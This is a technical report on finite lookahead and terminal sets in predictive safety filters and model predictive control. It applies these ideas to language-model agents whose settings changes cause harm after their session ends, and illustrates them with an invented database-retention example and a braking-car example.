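# Finite lookahead and the delayed consequences of AI agent actions

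## Agents, lookahead and effects that arrive late

Lookahead means working out what an action will lead to before taking it. A chess program looks ahead when it tries out possible moves and replies before choosing what to play. The controller of a self-driving car does so when it simulates the next few seconds before braking or steering. Computing time is finite, so every such program looks ahead only to some point, called its lookahead horizon, and whatever happens beyond that point has no influence on its choice. In control engineering, a controller that checks only a few steps ahead can still keep a machine safe indefinitely, provided that every plan it accepts ends in a suitable set of states. The equivalent for software agents built on language models is much less clear. These agents change settings and schedule jobs whose consequences may appear hours or weeks later, long after the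 agent has stopped running.

### Agents and sessions

A large language model by itself produces text, which changes nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent is a model with tools. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) says an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a wording he settled on after crowdsourcing 211 definitions on Twitter. The model requests an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness, the program around the model, executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. The loop continues until it meets a stopping condition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, adopts a looser definition that covers any AI system with tools for taking actions, including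 sending messages to other agents.

Agents differ from chatbots mostly in their side effects. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a database, a person still has to type the command and may decide not to, but an agent will already have run it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security work on agents, adds that a small error early in a long series of actions can cascade into a large one later, and that people often oversee agents only intermittently.

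In discussing delayed effects, this report uses "session" to mean the time during which an agent is running and able to correct its own work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for long-running agents, uses the word for the stored log of everything that happened, which survives even if the harness crashes. Someone has to start an agent on that log again before anything can be corrected. While running, an agent has a good chance of repairing its mistakes, because when a command fails, the model receives the error message and tries something else. That feedback covers only what goes wrong before the loop stops.

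Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works at a stretch by timing each turn from when the agent starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A session can contain many turns, so session lengths would be higher than these figures, which come from a single product at a time when people's use of it was changing quickly. Anthropic has also described autonomous coding sessions of several hours, but even these are short compared with the three months between quarterly reports.

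An agent's next session does not automatically continue from the last one. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers work around this by having the agent leave files for later sessions, which helps if there is a later session and the files contain the information it needs.

An agent can also set itself a reminder, but the usual kind is easily interrupted. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a scheduled task that belongs to a session fires only while the program is running, so closing the terminal stops it. Recurring tasks expire after seven days. If the user resumes the session later, Claude Code restores the unexpired tasks but does not make up the runs they missed. Work that has to survive the session needs a different mechanism, such as a schedule in the cloud or on GitHub, so somebody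 who wants the agent to look again in three weeks has to set that up deliberately. By contrast, a cleanup job that an agent configures inside a database keeps running even if the agent no longer exists.

### State, action and constraint

Some terms from control theory and reinforcement learning apply to software agents with little change. The state is the condition of the environment at a given time, which for a software agent includes the files, database contents, settings and jobs waiting to run. Qi and colleagues distinguish the state from the agent's observations, which are the evidence from which it has to infer the state, such as the output of a command or the text on a screen. The observations often leave out much of the state. For example, if another team runs a report on the same table every quarter, that is part of the environment even if the agent's session never showed it.

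An action is a single tool call that moves the environment from one state to another. If the agent takes action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>* at step *t*, a transition function *P*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) gives the probability of each possible next state. The environment may also change between the agent's actions or after the last one, because other people and programs act on it too.

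A safety constraint rules out certain states or certain actions. For example, "Never run a delete command on the production database" restricts actions, while "The sales table must always hold the last 90 days of rows" restricts states. An agent can obey every constraint on its actions and still bring about a forbidden state, because its actions may lead another program to delete the rows later.

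The period over which a constraint must hold also matters. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) defines a system as operating safely if its states and inputs (the control engineer's word for actions) satisfy the constraints at every future time step, with at least some chosen probability. By this demanding definition, a system that satisfies all its constraints now but is bound to violate one in three weeks is not safe now.

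### Looking ahead, and where it stops

Finite lookahead caused problems early in computer chess. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term Horizon Effect for errors that arise because a program scores positions wherever its search rule makes it stop. Suppose a program searches six half-moves deep and finds that it loses its queen on the sixth. It also finds that sacrificing a rook delays the loss to the eighth. Within six half-moves, the sacrifice appears to lose only a rook, so the program chooses it and ends up losing both pieces. Searching eight half-moves deep would fix this case, but similar errors would remain with losses on the ninth or tenth. Chess programs therefore also search further when captures or checks are pending, and score the position only after these have been resolved.

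For language-model agents, the corresponding mechanism is the guardrail, a check on what the agent does. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive guardrails, which judge a proposed action against the current state, from predictive guardrails, which judge it by its predicted consequences before the agent carries it out. The paper's main example is an agent that has to get a Python project running and changes the Python version of the whole machine to do it. The project runs, but package managers and important services that depended on the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. A reactive guardrail would probably allow the change because it looks like a harmless upgrade at the time. In another example, deleting log files causes no problem until an auditor wants them.

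The predictions come from a world model, which in this line of work is usually a language model asked to describe the environment after the action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested predictions up to six steps ahead on digital office work and up to three on household tasks. A step there is one entry in the record of the agent's actions, not a unit of time, so six steps may take only a few minutes. If a database deletes rows overnight, after the agent's last action, the deletion can't be placed on that scale because there are no later actions to count.

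### The question

A predictive safety filter allows a proposed action only if it can find a safe plan that starts with that action and ends in a terminal set, a set of states from which a known policy keeps the system safe forever. Otherwise, in Wabersich and Zeilinger's design, the filter substitutes an action that differs as little as possible from the proposed one. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) states that the safety guarantee requires the terminal set to be invariant, meaning that the system can stay inside the set once it enters.

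The filter keeps working for as long as the machine does. At every time step it looks for a new plan, and if it finds none it can fall back on the old one. An agent can no longer react once its session ends, but the jobs it scheduled and the settings it changed carry on. The terminal set at the end of an agent's plan therefore has to guarantee that everything afterwards stays safe. Obvious end conditions such as "all tests pass" or "the task is done" don't guarantee this, because they describe only the moment at which the agent stops.

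### The retention example

In an invented example, someone asks an agent on day 0 to free disk space on a database server. At 15:00 the agent finds a large table that keeps rows for 365 days and cuts this retention period to 30 days. It runs the automated tests, which all pass, and its session ends at 15:20. At 02:00 on day 1 a cleanup job deletes every row older than 30 days, about eleven months of data. The last full backup before the deletion dates from 01:00 that night, and the operators keep it for 14 days. At 09:00 on day 20 a quarterly report that needs 90 days of rows from the table fails because the older ones are gone.

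The mechanism is ordinary. Microsoft's *Retention policy*, a documentation page for one of its database products, specifies that a changed retention period applies to existing data as well as new data, so editing one number can delete rows that have been there for months. The delay between the edit and the deletion is also realistic. Cockroach Labs, which makes CockroachDB, warns that the database may not delete expired rows right away but schedules them for deletion, and an older version of the company's documentation mentions a background job with an interval that the user sets for each table. For another type of table, Microsoft describes a background task that deletes aged rows in chunks of up to 10,000.

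Some real products have a grace period for recovering deleted data. The one in *Retention policy* keeps deleted data recoverable inside the database for 14 days by default. The invented product in the example has no grace period, and the backup is the only other copy of the old rows.

The timeline shows what a check would find when the session ends, on day 1 once the job has run, and on day 20 when the report fails.

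| Time | Event | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 15:00 | The agent cuts the retention setting from 365 days to 30 | |
| **Day 0, 15:20** | The session ends | The setting is at 30. All 365 days of rows are still in the table, all tests pass, and the old rows still take up their disk space |
| Day 1, 01:00 | The last full backup before the deletion | |
| Day 1, 02:00 | The cleanup job deletes all rows older than 30 days | |
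| **Day 1, after 02:00** | | The old rows are gone from the table and the backup still has them. No report has failed |
| Day 15, 01:00 | The 14 days of the backup run out | |
| **Day 20, 09:00** | The quarterly report fails | The report lacks rows that it needs. The backup that held them no longer exists |

At 15:20 the request is still unfulfilled, because the job that deletes rows to free space does not run until 02:00. That run will also cause the damage. Until then, the table's contents are the same as before the agent arrived. The only visible change is the number 30 in the settings, and someone would have to know about both the cleanup job and the report to recognize it as a problem. Changing the number back to 365 before 02:00 would prevent the whole loss.

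This makes it hard to classify such an action in statistics on agents. In the same study of Claude users, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude rated each call separately, without seeing how calls combine into longer sequences. A call that changes a retention setting would reasonably be rated reversible, because the change can still be undone at 15:20.

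A person who checks on day 1 will find the loss if they compare the row count with the previous day's. If they only search for errors, they will find nothing, because the job ran as configured and freed disk space as requested. By day 20 the failed report reveals the missing rows without anyone checking, but their only copy expired more than five days earlier.

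## Why a short lookahead needs a safe set at its end

The check at 15:20 in the retention example passes because the damage comes after the period it covers. A car heading for a wall can pass a short check for the same reason, and simple arithmetic shows what that check misses and how to fix it.

### The braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s toward a wall 25 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second. Suppose a safety check looks one second ahead and passes if the car can avoid the wall for that long. Under full braking, the car covers 20 × 1 − ½ × 5 × 1² = 17.5 m in the first second, which leaves 7.5 m, so the check passes. It would pass even if the driver didn't brake, because the car would cover only 20 m.

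But the car can no longer stop in time. A car with speed *v* and maximum braking *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 20²/10 = 40 m. Even with full braking, it hits the wall after about 1.55 seconds, at roughly 12 m/s. If it has been travelling at a steady 20 m/s, its last chance to stop was three quarters of a second ago, when the wall was 40 m away.

Adding a condition on the car's state at the end of the second fixes the check. The terminal set contains every state in which the distance *d* to the wall is at least the stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), and the check passes only if the car can be in that set one second from now. After a second of full braking, the car is 7.5 m from the wall and moving at 15 m/s, but it needs 22.5 m to stop. The check therefore rejects the current state, with the same one-second lookahead.

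For this to work, a car inside the set must be able to stay there. Full braking for *t* seconds uses up a distance of *vt* − ½*at*². The speed falls to *v* − *at*, so the stopping distance becomes

(*v* − *at*)²/(2*a*) = *v*²/(2*a*) − *vt* + ½*at*²

which is shorter than before by exactly the distance the car has covered. The margin *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) therefore stays the same until the car stands still. A car that starts at 20 m/s with exactly 40 m to go has 22.5 m left at 15 m/s, 10 m left at 10 m/s, 2.5 m left at 5 m/s, and touches the wall at speed zero. The car at 25 m has a margin of −15 m, and no amount of braking changes that.

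A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available input can keep the system inside. The braking set is of this kind, since the car stays in it only if a driver or controller keeps pressing the brake. A car standing on level ground stays put with no input, so the standing states form a set that is invariant without control. Either kind of set works for a car with a working controller, but the difference matters for a software agent, which stops acting when its session ends.

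### The filter as an optimization problem

In their paper on nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger write the predictive safety filter as an optimization problem that a computer solves again at every time step. The proposed input *u<sub>L</sub>* comes from a learning algorithm that knows nothing about safety, though it could equally come from a student driver. In the simplest version, which they call nominal, the filter has an exact model *f* of the system, at least in part of the state space. With *x* for states, *u* for inputs and *N* for the lookahead horizon in steps, the problem has these lines:

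| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minimize ‖*u<sub>L</sub>* − *u*<sub>0</sub>‖ | The first input of the plan should differ as little as possible from the proposed one |
| *x*<sub>0</sub> = the current state | The plan starts where the system is now |
| *x<sub>i+1</sub>* = *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>i</sub>*) | Each planned state follows from the previous one according to the model |
| *x<sub>i</sub>* in *X*, *u<sub>i</sub>* in *U* | Every state and input on the way satisfies the constraints |
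| (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>i</sub>*) in *Z* | The plan stays in the region where the model is exact |
| *x<sub>N</sub>* in *S* | The last state lies in the terminal set |

The filter applies only *u*<sub>0</sub>, then measures the new state and solves the problem again. If a safe plan can start with the proposed input, the minimum is zero and the input goes through unchanged. The other *N* − 1 inputs are needed only to show that a safe continuation exists, and the system may never apply them.

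Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall and the driver wants to hold 20 m/s for another second. That would leave 30 m, but the car needs 40 m to stop from that speed, so the filter has to intervene. The gentlest braking that ends in the terminal set is about 2.3 m/s². It leaves the car 31.2 m from the wall at 17.7 m/s. That is its stopping distance at that speed, so it must then brake fully to stop in time. A passenger would prefer earlier, more even braking. Wabersich and Zeilinger leave comfort and other goals to the controller that proposes the inputs, and they argue that this division makes a filter easier to find than a good controller.

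### When the search finds no plan

The filter also needs a rule for the case in which no plan of full length exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger's Algorithm 1 works as follows at each step:

1. If a plan of *N* steps exists, apply its first input and note the time.
2. If there is none, solve the same problem with a shorter horizon: *N* minus the number of steps since the last full plan. Apply the first input of the result.
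3. If *N* steps have gone by since the last full plan, use the fallback policy that belongs to the terminal set.

If the horizon is five steps and the filter last finds a full plan at step 10, it looks for a four-step plan at step 11, a three-step plan at step 12, and so on down to a one-step plan at step 14. At step 15 the system is in the terminal set and the fallback policy takes over. If the filter finds a five-step plan at any point, it returns to normal operation.

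The shorter search always succeeds if the model is exact, because the system is then where the old plan predicted and the rest of that plan still leads to the terminal set. The filter could follow the rest of the old plan, but searching again may find another safe plan whose first input is closer to the proposed one.

### Why an invariant terminal set always leaves a plan

If the terminal set is control-invariant, the filter never needs the second and third rules. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) sketches the standard proof for a version of the problem in which the model is exact everywhere, so the line about the region *Z* is unnecessary.

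Invariance here means that *S* lies inside *X*, and that for every state *x* in *S* the fallback policy π supplies a permitted input π(*x*) for which *f*(*x*, π(*x*)) is in *S* again. Suppose that at step *k* the filter has a plan with inputs *u*<sub>0</sub>, …, *u<sub>N−1</sub>* and states *x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x<sub>N</sub>*. It applies *u*<sub>0</sub>, and the system moves to *x*<sub>1</sub>. Now drop the first input and append one step of the fallback policy:

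*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u<sub>N−1</sub>*, π(*x<sub>N</sub>*)

This is again a list of *N* inputs, and it satisfies every line of the problem at step *k* + 1:

- It starts from *x*<sub>1</sub>, the current state.
- The inputs *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>N−1</sub>* and the states *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N−1</sub>* satisfied the constraints in the old plan, and they are the same now.
- *x<sub>N</sub>* was the old end point. It lies in *S* and therefore in *X*.
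- π(*x<sub>N</sub>*) is a permitted input, and the state that follows it is in *S* because *S* is invariant.

So a plan exists at step *k* + 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. Because every plan satisfies the constraints, recursive feasibility means that one safe plan at the start is enough to keep the system safe forever. The construction only guarantees that the search has at least one solution, so the filter may choose a different plan.

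Suppose the car's terminal set contains only states in which it is stopped in front of the wall, and the plan is four seconds of full braking from 20 m/s. One second later, the shifted plan is three seconds of braking followed by one second of standing still. Without the terminal constraint, the plan could end with the car moving at 15 m/s, 7.5 m from the wall, and there would soon be no safe input left to append.

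### A terminal set that the system may leave

In the nonlinear paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger use a weaker condition than invariance. They assume a known policy that, starting from any state in the terminal set, satisfies all constraints forever, even if the system leaves the set.

The paper's simulation uses such a set. A motor has to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees), and the pendulum must never go beyond 185 degrees on one side or 60 degrees on the other. The terminal set contains the states within 30 degrees of hanging down with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second, and the fallback policy is to switch the motor off. The pendulum then swings back and forth and comes to rest, far from both limits. But with the paper's values for length, mass and friction, a pendulum released at 30 degrees passes the lowest point roughly three times as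 fast as the terminal set allows, so it is outside the set at that moment even though it is still safe.

With a set like this, the shift argument fails at its last step. The appended step of the fallback policy may end outside *S*, which would make the shifted plan invalid. The search may still find another plan, but it is not guaranteed to.

In the car example, the search for a new plan can fail even though a safe action exists. Suppose the terminal set contains only speeds between 10 and 15 m/s, again with *d* at least *v*²/(2*a*), and the fallback policy is full braking. If the car starts at 15 m/s, 22.5 m from the wall, a one-second plan of full braking ends at 10 m/s and 10 m, inside the set. At the next step the search fails, because the car would have to be doing at least 10 m/s a second later, and by then it would have reached the wall. Full braking would still stop it just in time.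 A filter that only looked for new plans would not find that action, so Algorithm 1 keeps track of the last full plan and ends with the fallback policy.

In the 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger call invariance the usual assumption about a terminal set. The weaker assumption is close to it in practice. If the fallback policy depends only on the current state, the terminal set and all the states the policy passes through from there together form an invariant set that satisfies the constraints. Under the weaker assumption, the engineer doesn't have to work out what that larger set is.

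Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, develop both variants for linear systems with bounded disturbances:

| | Any safe terminal set | Invariant terminal set |
|---|---|---|
| What the fallback policy must do | Satisfy the constraints forever | Also keep the undisturbed system inside the set |
| Is there always a new plan? | No | Yes, if there is one at the start |
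| What the filter does without one | Follows the stored plan, with corrections for disturbances, and then the fallback policy | The case does not arise |
| What the filter has to remember | The last plan and how much of it is left | Nothing |
| States from which safety is proven | All states that have a plan, plus the terminal set | All states that have a plan |

The invariant variant is simpler to run. The general one can start from any behavior engineers know to be safe, even if they can't describe an invariant set around it. In both variants, the terminal set can grow during operation. Later plans can safely end at any state for which the filter has found a plan and, if the optimization problem is convex, at any state between those states. In a simulation of a mass on a spring with a ten-step horizon, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

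### What a longer horizon adds

With a terminal set, safety no longer depends on the horizon length *N*. Instead, *N* determines how many states the filter accepts, because the filter accepts exactly the states from which the system can reach the terminal set in *N* steps without violating a constraint.

If the car's terminal set is standstill, for example, every plan must end with the car stopped. The car can slow by at most 5 m/s each second, so a one-second plan can meet this requirement only if the car starts at 5 m/s or less.

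| Horizon | Highest speed with a plan | Distance needed at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 3 seconds | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 4 seconds | 20 m/s | 40 m |

With a one-second horizon, this filter is safe but nearly useless, because it would never let the car go faster than 5 m/s, even on an empty road with the wall a kilometer away. A four-second horizon permits 20 m/s. With the braking set, *d* at least *v*²/(2*a*), a one-second horizon also permits 20 m/s, because the set already contains every state from which the car can still stop. A longer horizon would then gain nothing, since no input can turn a negative margin into a positive one.

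An engineer can therefore either compute a large terminal set in advance or run a longer search while the system operates. For the car, the best possible terminal set is a one-line formula, but this is unusual. In the 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger note that large safe sets can often be computed only for systems with up to three or four state variables. The predictive filter avoids most of this work by using a small, cautious terminal set and extending it with plans. Their pendulum filter plans 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, so it looks one second ahead.

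If the terminal set is invariant and the model is exact, any state accepted with a short horizon is also accepted with a longer one, because the planner can always add another step of the fallback policy. This isn't guaranteed if the system may leave the set, since the plan must be in the set at exactly step *N*. An inexact model causes a more serious problem.

### When the model is slightly wrong

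The shift argument assumes the system arrives exactly at *x*<sub>1</sub>. A real car only arrives near it, so the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong place and might cross a limit it had barely stayed within.

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by tightening the constraints. They scale each limit to 1 and allow the plan to use only 1 − ε<sub>*i*</sub> of it at step *i*, where

ε<sub>0</sub> = 0 and ε<sub>*i*+1</sub> = ε<sub>*i*</sub> + ε√(ρ<sup>*i*</sup>)

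The number ε sets the size of the safety margin. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can bring the system back to a planned course. Each step multiplies the remaining deviation by roughly √ρ.

The margin grows along the plan so that the old plan, with corrections, still satisfies the constraints one step later. The old step *i* + 1 has then become the new step *i*, and its limit has relaxed by ε√(ρ<sup>*i*</sup>). By step *i*, feedback has had *i* steps to reduce the initial deviation, and the extra room is enough to absorb what is left. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is a bound on the model error small enough that one plan at the start ensures safety at all later times with the chosen probability. The filter also keeps its plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain to meet this bound.

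The margins can become large. In the pendulum simulation, ε is 0.02 and ρ is 0.99. By the formula, the margin is 2% at the first step and 38% at the twentieth, so the plan has to end within about 19 degrees of hanging straight down instead of 30. At step 58 the margin would exceed 100% and no state would qualify, so a filter with these settings and a three-second horizon would reject everything. A longer horizon therefore lets the filter accept more states only as long as the model is good enough to justify small margins.

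In simulation, the learning algorithm with the one-second horizon swung the pendulum up after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of operation, without violating a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the constraints.

The linear paper uses a constant margin along the plan. Feedback keeps the real state inside a tube of fixed width around the planned state, and the plan stays far enough from every limit for the whole tube to fit. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated mass, spring and damper, using a model whose parameters were 20% off. The filter changed the proposed inputs only near the edge of the safe set. Without the filter, the same inputs broke the limits within the first few steps.

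Margins can also shrink as data come in. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that learns its model of the system while it runs. Its margin has one part for errors in the model and another for random noise. The first part tends to zero as measurements accumulate, provided the system moves in enough different ways to reveal how it behaves.

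But this filter constrains only the next state. If a permitted input exists, the next state is safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Without a terminal set, though, there may be no permitted input at the following step. A filter of this type could approve the car's state at 25 m from the wall. Farokhi and colleagues leave recursive feasibility to future work and say it would require an invariant set, among other things. Their probability also applies to each step separately. If δ is 1% and failures are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure can be as low as 37%. Wabersich and Zeilinger's definition of safe operation is stricter because its probability covers all time steps together.

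### Recovery when there is no plan

Every guarantee so far assumes that a plan exists at the start and that disturbances stay within the expected range. A strong gust of wind could push a vehicle into a state from which no plan reaches the terminal set. The optimization problem would then have no solution, and the filter would fail. The stored plan might not help either, because it starts from a different state.

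Predictive control barrier functions deal with this case. At each step, the algorithm in Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 paper first looks for the plan that violates the constraints least. Each state constraint gets a slack ξ<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0, the amount by which the plan may exceed it at step *i*, and the computer minimizes

α<sub>*f*</sub> ξ<sub>*N*</sub> + ‖ξ<sub>0</sub>‖ + … + ‖ξ<sub>*N*−1</sub>‖

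Here ξ<sub>*N*</sub> measures how far outside the terminal set the plan ends, and α<sub>*f*</sub> is a large weight. The limits on inputs stay strict, since a motor can't deliver more than its maximum torque. The algorithm then solves the ordinary filter problem with each state constraint relaxed by the slack it has computed. If a plan without violations exists, all the slacks are zero.

Relaxing the constraints in this way ensures that a plan always exists, but not that the system returns to safety, because the total violation might stay the same each time the plan shifts by a step. Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this in two ways. They tighten the constraints a little more at each successive step of the plan, so that every violation shrinks as it moves one step closer to the present. They also choose the terminal set using a control barrier function, which is zero or negative inside a safe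 set and positive outside it. In a region around the safe set, some permitted input always lowers this function by a definite amount, so if one plan has to end outside the terminal set, the next can end closer to it.

The main theorem is that the smallest achievable total violation is a control barrier function if α<sub>*f*</sub> is large enough. This minimum is zero wherever a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. The algorithm's inputs lower it at each step, so the state converges to the safe set. The guarantee holds for starting points in a bounded region, assuming no further disturbances, but it doesn't limit how long the return takes.

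In one of the paper's simulations, a car driving at about 5 m/s has to stay within 2 m of a center line, with a horizon of 50 steps (2.5 seconds). The runs started at the outermost points of the region from which the theory guarantees recovery, and all returned to the safe set.

This kind of recovery works only if the system can cross a limit and come back. A car that has drifted too far from the center line can steer back toward it. The car 25 m from the wall has not yet crossed a limit, but every plan takes it past the wall, and even with full braking it would stop 15 m beyond it. In the equations it could then reverse back out, but with a real wall it could not. Similarly, a deletion cannot be undone once the last backup has expired.

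## When looking further ahead is enough

A terminal set takes work to construct, and for software there may be no obvious candidate. An alternative is to leave it out and look further ahead. For the braking car, this works if its speed never exceeds 20 m/s, because it can then always stop within four seconds. Once a collision has become unavoidable, it happens within four seconds, so a check that looks slightly further ahead will find it.

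### The condition on the system

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) state the general condition in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. An engineer first specifies which states count as safety violations. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. The condition holds if there is a number *H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, the agent reaches a violation within *H* actions, whichever actions it takes.

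Suppose the model is exact and some plan avoids violations for *H* steps. Then the current state has a continuation that is safe forever, because every plan of that length from an irrecoverable state would contain a violation. A filter can use this by accepting an action only if it begins a safe plan of *H* + 1 steps. After the action, *H* safe steps remain, so the new state also has a continuation that is safe forever, and the first *H* + 1 steps of that continuation can serve as the next plan. This gives recursive feasibility without a terminal set.

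The extra step is necessary. If the car is 59.9 m from the wall, a four-second check would let it hold 20 m/s for another second, because three seconds of full braking after that would still leave it short of the wall. But at the end of that first second, the car would be 39.9 m from the wall and need 40 m to stop.

The recoverable states form a control-invariant set, so the long search has the same effect as a terminal set. The engineer must know an upper bound on *H* but doesn't have to describe the set.

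### A penalty that grows with the delay

Thomas and colleagues use the condition to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns to maximize the sum of its future rewards, where a reward *t* steps away counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times its size for some discount factor γ below 1. They change the rewards so that a violation brings −*C* at every step from then on. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most *r*<sub>max</sub> per step for *H* steps before the penalties start. A safe action can earn at least *r*<sub>min</sub> per step forever. The safe action is therefore worth more whenever

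*C* > (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>)/γ<sup>*H*</sup> − *r*<sub>max</sub>

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, *C* must exceed 0.11 if *H* is 10, 1.7 if *H* is 100, and about 23,000 if *H* is 1,000. Without an upper bound on the delay, no finite penalty would be enough.

The result extends to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, provided the set always contains the true one. The policy then calculates each action's value using the worst state in each set. If some action still has a value of at least *r*<sub>min</sub>/(1 − γ), the policy's choice is safe. Far from the training data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches that value.

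The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested departs from this theory. It simulates ten steps at a time with a group of learned models and averages over them rather than assuming the worst case, which worked less well, probably because it discouraged exploration. They tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to do so without touching its head to the ground. The algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than several methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of the violations, but it did not eliminate them. Nobody knows *H* for these robots. The researchers tried five and ten steps and kept ten because it worked slightly better.

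The proven result covers only deterministic systems, but the paper also sketches a version for random dynamics. This version counts an action as irrecoverable if even the best policy afterwards fails with probability at least *p*, and assumes that failure comes within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. The penalty formula divides by *q*γ<sup>*H*</sup> − *p*, which has to be positive but is always negative because, as the paper notes, *q* cannot exceed *p*. If rewards are never negative, no penalty meets the condition as written.

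### Control without terminal constraints

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system toward a target state. At each step, the controller computes the cheapest plan over *N* steps, applies its first input and starts again. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, prove that this can work with no terminal set at all. They make these assumptions:

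- The model is exact and there are no disturbances.
- The cost of a step is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it.
- In some neighborhood of the target, the total cost of getting there and staying there is at most a fixed multiple of the cost of one step.

They don't assume that the states allowed by the constraints form a control-invariant set, which would be hard to verify for a complex system.

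The proof considers the states from which the lowest-cost *N*-step plan costs at most *C*. Let *M* be the lowest possible cost of a step outside the neighborhood. A plan that stayed outside for all *N* steps would cost at least *NM*, so if *N* is greater than *C*/*M*, the plan has to enter the neighborhood. Boccia and colleagues show that with a larger *N*, the last step of the plan starts inside the neighborhood, where the third assumption guarantees that the plan can be continued. The neighborhood therefore serves the same purpose as the terminal set, but it isn't part of the optimization problem.

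This proof requires long horizons. If *C* is 100 times *M* and the multiple in the third assumption is no larger than 100, the formulas give *N* = 917. A refinement in the same paper roughly halves this.

In practice, much shorter horizons can be enough. Boccia and colleagues give an example with two state variables, *x*<sub>1</sub> between −100 and 100 and *x*<sub>2</sub> between −1 and 1. At each step, *x*<sub>1</sub> increases by *x*<sub>2</sub>, and *x*<sub>2</sub> doubles. The controller can adjust both variables, but the two adjustments together may not exceed 1 in size. The table shows the shortest horizon that brings the system to its target, zero, when *x*<sub>1</sub> starts at 0.5.

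| Starting value of *x*<sub>2</sub> | Shortest horizon that works |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 6 steps |
| 0.999 | 7 steps |
| 0.9999 | 10 steps |
| 0.99999 | 13 steps |
| 0.999999 | 16 steps |

If *x*<sub>2</sub> starts at exactly 1, the state is irrecoverable. The controller has to use its whole adjustment to keep *x*<sub>2</sub> at 1, so *x*<sub>1</sub> rises by 1 at every step and exceeds its limit at the hundredth. A check that only looked for violations within a horizon of 99 steps would accept this state.

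Sixteen steps are enough for the MPC controller because its cost function favors plans that move toward the target. A safety filter has no such cost function, and the proposed input may point away from every safe place, so the short horizons in the table don't carry over to it. A filter needs a different property, which Boccia and colleagues take from earlier work. If the set of states with a safe *N*-step plan stops shrinking once *N* reaches some length *N*<sub>0</sub>, then any horizon of at least *N*<sub>0</sub> + 1 gives recursive feasibility. Thomas and colleagues use essentially the same condition, including the extra step.

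Other work keeps the neighborhood but does not impose it as a constraint. Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, characterize a region of states for which the controller can drop the terminal constraint. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, build on this by adding a tail of extra steps to the plan, whose cost counts λ times as much as that of the other steps. A large λ heavily penalizes plans that end far from the target. In an example with the same dynamics as above but tighter limits on *x*<sub>1</sub>, ten ordinary steps and six tail steps are enough, and the region with a guarantee grows as λ rises to 10,000.

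The controller's total cost may be up to λ times the best possible, so at λ = 10,000 the bound on its performance is nearly meaningless. Leaving out the terminal set saves design work here, but it doesn't extend the guaranteed region beyond the states from which a controller with an explicit terminal set and the same ten ordinary steps would work.

### The horizon effect and quiet positions

The horizon effect, named by Berliner, may lead a chess program to sacrifice a rook just to push the loss of its queen beyond its search depth. The computer scientist Tony Marsland wrote in a 1992 article, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that such delaying moves can also weaken the position.

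ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Black's pawns will capture a white bishop on a4, and any human player can tell at once that it is lost. Early programs searched only about three half-moves ahead. If White makes a threat and Black answers it, two of those half-moves are used up, which can be enough to push the capture beyond the program's search.

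The usual remedy is quiescence search, which continues until the position is quiet. It resembles a terminal set because both restrict the states in which lookahead may end.

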